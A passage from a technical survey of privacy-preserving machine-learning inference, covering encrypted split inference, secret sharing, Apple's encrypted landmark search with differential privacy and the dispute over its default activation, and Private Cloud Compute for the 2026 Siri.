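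It is also hard to see why the edge machine needs the cloud. It has already done nearly all the computation, and it could do the 5,120 multiplications in a final layer for ten classes almost instantly. Keeping the last layer in the cloud might protect a vendor's weights briefly, but the edge machine knows the features and decrypts the scores, so it could normally solve for all the weights after 513 different pictures. In the experiments, the team even trained their own models on the edge machine.

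PRICE's designers argue that a shared edge machine saves each phone from storing its own keys and copy of the model, but they acknowledge that many modern phones could extract the features themselves. In an earlier design by Lam and colleagues, the user's device does this with a public feature extractor and then encrypts the features, so the picture never leaves the device. According to Nguyen, Manh and colleagues, that system encrypts each feature separately and needs extra ciphertexts for non-linear steps, which puts more work on the device.

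### The cost on the user's own device

Li, Zhang and Au measured that work in August 2026. In their system, the user's device runs the first layers and encrypts the activations, an edge server runs some of the next layers on encrypted data, and a cloud server finishes. They choose both cuts with a formula like Neurosurgeon's, but with a term for encryption:

$$T(q, e) = T_{\text{device}}(q) + T_{\text{encrypt}}(q) + T_{\text{network}}(q, e) + T_{\text{edge}}(q, e) + T_{\text{cloud}}(e)$$

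Here $q$ is the last layer on the device and $e$ is the last layer on the edge server. The device was a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small and fairly slow computer. The edge and cloud servers were 14-core and 56-core shares of a single machine with Intel Xeon processors. The model was the modified VGG16, and the times for CIFAR-10 are averages per picture:

| Plan | Encryption on the Pi | Edge server | Cloud server | Total |
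|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers in the cloud (estimate) | 5.9 s | – | 13,351 s | 13,357 s |
| Cuts only between blocks of layers | 16.6 s | 2,754 s | 1,247 s | 4,019 s |
| Cuts between individual layers | 16.6 s | 215 s | 800 s | 1,033 s |

The 5.9 seconds in the first row covers only encryption. The Pi takes 0.639 seconds per ciphertext, and each picture needs an average of 9.25 ciphertexts. Running the first few layers on the Pi greatly reduces the servers' work, but it raises the encryption time to 16.6 seconds. The activations after those layers contain 401,408 numbers, compared with 150,528 in the picture, so they fill 26 ciphertexts. The Pi takes 0.66 seconds to run the layers.

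Those 26 ciphertexts total about 95 MB for one small picture. Li and colleagues calculated the upload time for a connection of 1,000 megabits per second rather than measuring it. At 10 megabits per second, the upload would take over a minute, which adds little to the 17 minutes of computation. They describe the system as a prototype for processing batches of pictures, not for live use.

The fastest way to keep the picture private would be to run the whole model on the Pi. The first layers contain about 30% of the arithmetic, so at the same speed the full model would take about 2 seconds, if its 540 MB of weights fitted in memory. But in the experiment, the model's owner doesn't want to hand over the model and allows no more than 0.3% of the weights on the device. As a result, the user waits 17 minutes and the servers do a huge amount of work.

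### Dividing the data between servers

Secure multi-party computation replaces much of this encryption with messages between several machines, none of which can read the data alone. One such method, secret sharing, avoids the large ciphertexts of homomorphic encryption in linear layers, as *TL++* points out. *Split Happens* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2025) replaces the homomorphic encryption of *Split Ways* with a related method. The client hides its activations with a random mask and sends them to two servers. Each server gets half of a key for the non-linear steps, and the servers' results add up to the right answer. The servers can therefore run several layers instead of one, but they could recover the data if they worked together. On a desktop PC, training on handwritten digits took 171 minutes instead of 1.4, and accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.2%. On CIFAR pictures, accuracy fell from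 65.8% to 45.8%. AriaNN, which protects the whole network with similar methods, took about four times as long but reached 65.6%, so the low accuracy may come from how *Split Happens* applies the method.

Hybrid systems such as GAZELLE and DELPHI use homomorphic encryption for linear layers and garbled circuits for non-linear ones. In a garbled circuit, one machine encrypts every step of a small calculation so that another can carry it out without learning the inputs. Garbled circuits avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from replacing non-linear steps with formulas, but the user's device has to take part throughout. Chen and Khisti involve the device only in the first few layers and leave the rest to a group of servers. The device spent up to 9.9 times less time on each request and exchanged up to 18.5 times less data than with DELPHI.

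### How far this reaches language models on phones

PRICE, the work on choosing encrypted cuts, and *Split Ways* and its successors were tested on small classifiers or image models. None of the tests encrypted data on an actual phone, and the phone in PRICE only sent a picture.

Sending encrypted activations would not be the main problem for a language model. Each token in Mistral 7B has 4,096 activations, which exactly fill one of PRICE's ciphertexts. The phone would upload about 263 KB per token instead of 8 KB, which a good connection could handle.

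The server's work is much harder. PRICE's cloud server took 74 milliseconds to apply one layer of 768,000 weights, and its encryption settings don't allow the result of one multiplication to be multiplied again. A server holding most of a 7-billion-weight model would have to apply thousands of times as many weights for every token. It would also have to multiply encrypted activations by each other in the attention layers and compute non-linear steps throughout the model.

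The server could send the activations back to the phone for each non-linear step, as the hybrid systems do with more protection. With a round-trip delay of 80 milliseconds, even one round trip per layer would add 2.4 seconds per token in a 30-layer model. If the phone decrypted the activations at every layer, its owner could also collect the inputs and outputs of each linear step and solve for the weights. Phones can already use homomorphic encryption for much simpler calculations, such as the comparisons in Apple's encrypted landmark search.

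## Apple's encrypted landmark search

Apple's landmark search, which it calls Enhanced Visual Search, lets someone type "Golden Gate Bridge" into the Photos app and find their pictures of it, even those with no location attached. It is a rare case of homomorphic encryption being used on ordinary phones. Rishi and Mughees (2025), in *Apple's Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale*, say that Apple uses this encryption for several features on more than a billion devices.

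The phone runs a complete neural network, and the server compares the output with a database. The comparison uses the same arithmetic as PRICE's encrypted last layer, with one row of numbers per landmark instead of one per class. But in Apple's system the phone does all the earlier work and keeps the key, so no other machine receives the photo.

### From a photo to a label

Apple described the steps in October 2024. Suppose a user photographs the Chapel Bridge in Lucerne.

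1. A model on the phone looks for a region of the picture that may contain a landmark.
2. The phone turns that region into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar-looking places. It rounds each number to 8 bits, which allows 256 different values. For example, it could multiply −0.9, 1.5 and 0.5 by 80 to get −72, 120 and 40.
3. Apple's database is divided into shards, each holding embeddings that resemble one another. The phone has a list of typical embeddings for the shards and picks the closest.
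4. The phone encrypts the embedding and sends it with the shard number, which the server can read.
5. The server compares the encrypted embedding with every landmark in that shard. It packs the scores into one ciphertext and returns it with details of the candidates, such as their names.
6. The phone decrypts the scores. A small model then chooses the best candidate, using the scores, location data stored on the phone, and each landmark's popularity. The phone saves the name with the photo.

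The comparison in step 5 multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. If the database has (−70, 118, 45) for the Chapel Bridge and (90, 40, 105) for the Eiffel Tower, the photo scores 21,000 against the first and 2,520 against the second.

Apple encrypts the embedding with BFV, a scheme named after Brakerski, Fan and Vercauteren. BFV works with whole numbers and rounds away the small errors that CKKS leaves in its answers. In the earlier toy example, it would turn 15.06 back into exactly 15. The landmarks themselves are not encrypted, so the server only has to multiply encrypted numbers by ordinary ones. *Wally* (2024), the paper behind Apple's search method, timed this operation at 0.02 milliseconds on an Intel Xeon processor, compared with 2.5 milliseconds for multiplying two ciphertexts.

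### Why the shard number needs protection

The phone could avoid the server by downloading the whole database, but Rishi and Mughees calculate that 50 million landmarks would take up 12 GB. The server could also search every shard for every photo, which would make the shard number unnecessary. Tiptoe, an earlier private search system, searches every shard. With 10,000 processor cores and 3.2 million entries, it would handle an estimated 909 queries per second and transfer 17.4 MB per query. Apple wanted tens of thousands of queries per second and less than 1 MB per query.

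Searching one shard is much faster but reveals which shard the phone chose. A shard of similar-looking places might contain mostly covered wooden bridges, or mostly mosques. Anyone who sees the shard number can then infer what kind of place the photo probably shows, without breaking the encryption.

### Fake queries and a relay

Apple's answer is to hide each phone's choice among many others. The method in *Wally* works in batches, which last from seconds to minutes:

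1. Each phone draws a random number of fake queries for the batch and gives them random shard numbers. The fakes contain an encrypted list of zeros, which the server can't distinguish from an encrypted photo.
2. The phone sends its real and fake queries separately, at random moments.
3. A relay run by another company passes them on without the phone's internet address. The relay knows who sent a query but can't read it, while Apple's server can read the shard number but doesn't know who sent it.
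4. The server answers every query, and the phone ignores the answers to its fakes.

The phone makes new encryption keys for every query, because a reused key would show that two queries came from the same phone. The rotation keys account for most of the data it sends. To reduce this, the phone sends only one key for small rotations and one for large ones, and the server combines them to reach every position.

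At the end of a batch, the server has a count of queries for each shard but doesn't know how many were real. In tests on a collection of web pages, with 256 shards and 500,000 users, *Wally* reports about 26,000 queries per second and 0.56 MB per query, including the fakes. The speed is a one-core measurement multiplied by 10,000. It may be somewhat too high, because the paper counts fewer than two fakes per user at this setting, while its own formula gives about 3.3.

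### What ε = 0.8 means

Differential privacy limits how much the server's view can depend on any one user. If $M(X)$ is what the server sees with a certain user's photos included, and $M(X')$ is what it sees without them, then for any set of outcomes $S$

$$\Pr[M(X) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X') \in S] + \delta$$

Apple uses ε = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for each user's photo library. Since $e^{0.8}$ is about 2.2, any pattern of queries can be at most 2.2 times as likely with the user's photos as without them, apart from a failure chance of roughly one in a million. (Rishi and Mughees give δ as 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.)

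Suppose someone at Apple suspects that a certain user has photographed the Chapel Bridge. The table shows how much the server's counts could strengthen that suspicion, ignoring δ. The middle column uses ε = 0.1, the stricter setting in the *Wally* tests.

| Suspicion beforehand | Highest afterwards, ε = 0.1 | Highest afterwards, ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 19.8% |
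| 50% | 52.5% | 69.0% |

With Apple's setting, the counts could therefore at most roughly double the probability that a weak suspicion is correct, but they couldn't make it nearly certain. They would usually reveal less.

### What the guarantee depends on

The protection comes from the crowd. With Apple's ε and δ, and one lookup per phone, the formulas in *Wally* require about 560 fake queries per shard in each batch. That total varies randomly by about 85, which easily hides one extra real query. With 256 shards, 500,000 phones could share the work by sending about 0.3 fakes each, while 5,000 phones would have to send about 29 each. If phones expect a crowd of 500,000 and only 50,000 take part, each shard gets a tenth of the fakes it needs. (Apple's real numbers of shards and phones may be quite different.)

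The relay protects any one phone more than the fake queries do. In the example with 500,000 phones, about 94% would send no fakes in a given batch, and the rest would send several. If the relay shared its records with Apple, most real queries would have no fakes from the same phone to obscure them. Apple would know which address had queried which shard, though it still couldn't decrypt the embedding.

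Dishonest users could also weaken the protection by withholding their fake queries. If 10% of users did this, honest phones would need to send only 11% more fakes to make up for it.

The privacy guarantee is harder to assess over time because people keep taking pictures. Apple states its privacy setting for a whole library, which should cover many photos, but doesn't say what period it covers. By the simplest accounting, the ε values from separate batches add up, so five batches at 0.8 would make 4. Since $e^4$ is about 55, that is a much weaker guarantee, though more careful accounting would give a lower total.

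### The dispute over switching it on

Apple turned the feature on by default. According to The Register, quoted in beSpacific's *Apple auto-opts everyone into having their photos analyzed by AI for landmarks*, it probably arrived with iOS 18.1 on 28 October 2024, four days after the technical article. Few people noticed until 28 December, when the software developer Jeff Johnson wrote that he had found the setting already on.

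In *Privacy of Photos.app's Enhanced Visual Search* (2025), Michael Tsai collects the arguments that followed. Johnson objected that privacy includes control over one's own data as well as secrecy, so good encryption can't replace consent. Tsai added that people can't effectively opt out if their phones start sending data about their photos before they use the search. Becker, in *No opt-in*, reported that switching the feature off apparently doesn't undo what the phone has already sent.

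Matthew Green, a cryptographer, liked the idea of the service but wanted to study how much information it leaked before it started running. By the time he heard about it, it was already on in his phone, and he had just taken about 400 photos of recognisable places on holiday. Nick Heer, a technology writer, thought Apple had built the service responsibly in nearly every way but explained it so poorly that it was hard to trust.

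Some readers defended Apple. One argued that people are already asked for permission too often, and that Johnson hadn't shown any identifiable data reaching Apple. Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos* says that the company doesn't link requests to an account or store them after returning the results, which would leave nothing to delete. The December 2025 version of Apple's *Photos & Privacy* still tells users how to turn the feature off.

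Green's complaint seems the hardest to dismiss on technical grounds. Apple has published the code for its encryption, and anyone can check the proof in *Wally*. But the protection also depends on how many phones take part and whether the relay's records stay private, and outsiders can't determine either from the code.

Another critic warned that a government could order Apple to add other pictures to the database, such as political symbols, and make phones report a match. The encryption wouldn't prevent this, because the phone decrypts the result itself and Apple's servers wouldn't need to read anybody's query. Apple would have to change the phone's software to report matches, and researchers might notice the change.

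### The 2026 assistant sends whole requests

Siri works differently. In June 2026 Apple announced a new version built on five models, which it developed with Google:

| Model | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, 3 billion weights | On the device |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced, 20 billion weights | On the most capable devices |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers |
| ADM 3 Cloud, for images | Apple's servers |
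| AFM 3 Cloud Pro, for the hardest tasks | Nvidia chips in Google Cloud |

Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, describes the rebuilt Siri as routing queries from models on the device to Google Cloud. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), the phone sends the prompt, the choice of model and its settings to a server, which runs a complete model on the prompt. This differs from split inference, in which the phone runs the first layers and sends their activations to the server.

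The larger device model is divided differently, between flash storage and memory. Its 20 billion weights stay in the phone's flash storage. For each prompt, the phone loads a selection of them into memory, and the model uses 1 to 4 billion at a time. The phone keeps that selection for a while because flash is too slow to load a new one for every token. The mixture-of-experts models that caused problems for TZ-LLM make a new selection for each token.

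### What protects a prompt on the server

A server can't run a large language model on encrypted prompts at a useful speed, so Private Cloud Compute has to decrypt them. Apple protects the prompts by controlling which servers can decrypt them and what those servers can do afterwards.

The phone first asks for a few available servers. Its request goes through a relay run by another company and carries a single-use credential that doesn't identify the user, so an attacker can't easily steer one person's requests to a compromised machine. Each server proves which software it is running, and the phone encrypts the prompt only for servers whose software appears in a public log. Researchers can download and inspect that software.

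The server checks its software when it starts and accepts only code that Apple has signed. It has no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose log where a prompt might end up. It deletes the prompt after answering, and each restart makes anything left on its data drive unreadable.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes additional protections for the servers at Google: protected virtual machines based on Intel's TDX, similar protection on the Nvidia chips, and a permanent, verifiable record of the hardware. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) say in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google also built the underlying host software as open source. TDX is one of the systems whose encrypted memory can reveal when values repeat to someone who taps the wires. Apple says it doesn't rely on such technology alone to stop side channels. When it announced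 the expansion, it planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

These measures can fail if the software has a bug. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Private Cloud Compute that let a file path lead outside its intended folder. Apple paid Drinor Selmanaj, who discovered the flaw, $150,000. Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026) reports that Selmanaj exploited a faulty check during start-up to write files with the highest privileges, then diverted data related to AI requests to his own machine. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises Private Cloud Compute for its closed design and proprietary hardware, which stop other companies from adopting it.

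An attacker with the same control over a landmark search server would find shard numbers and encrypted embeddings, but no key to decrypt them.
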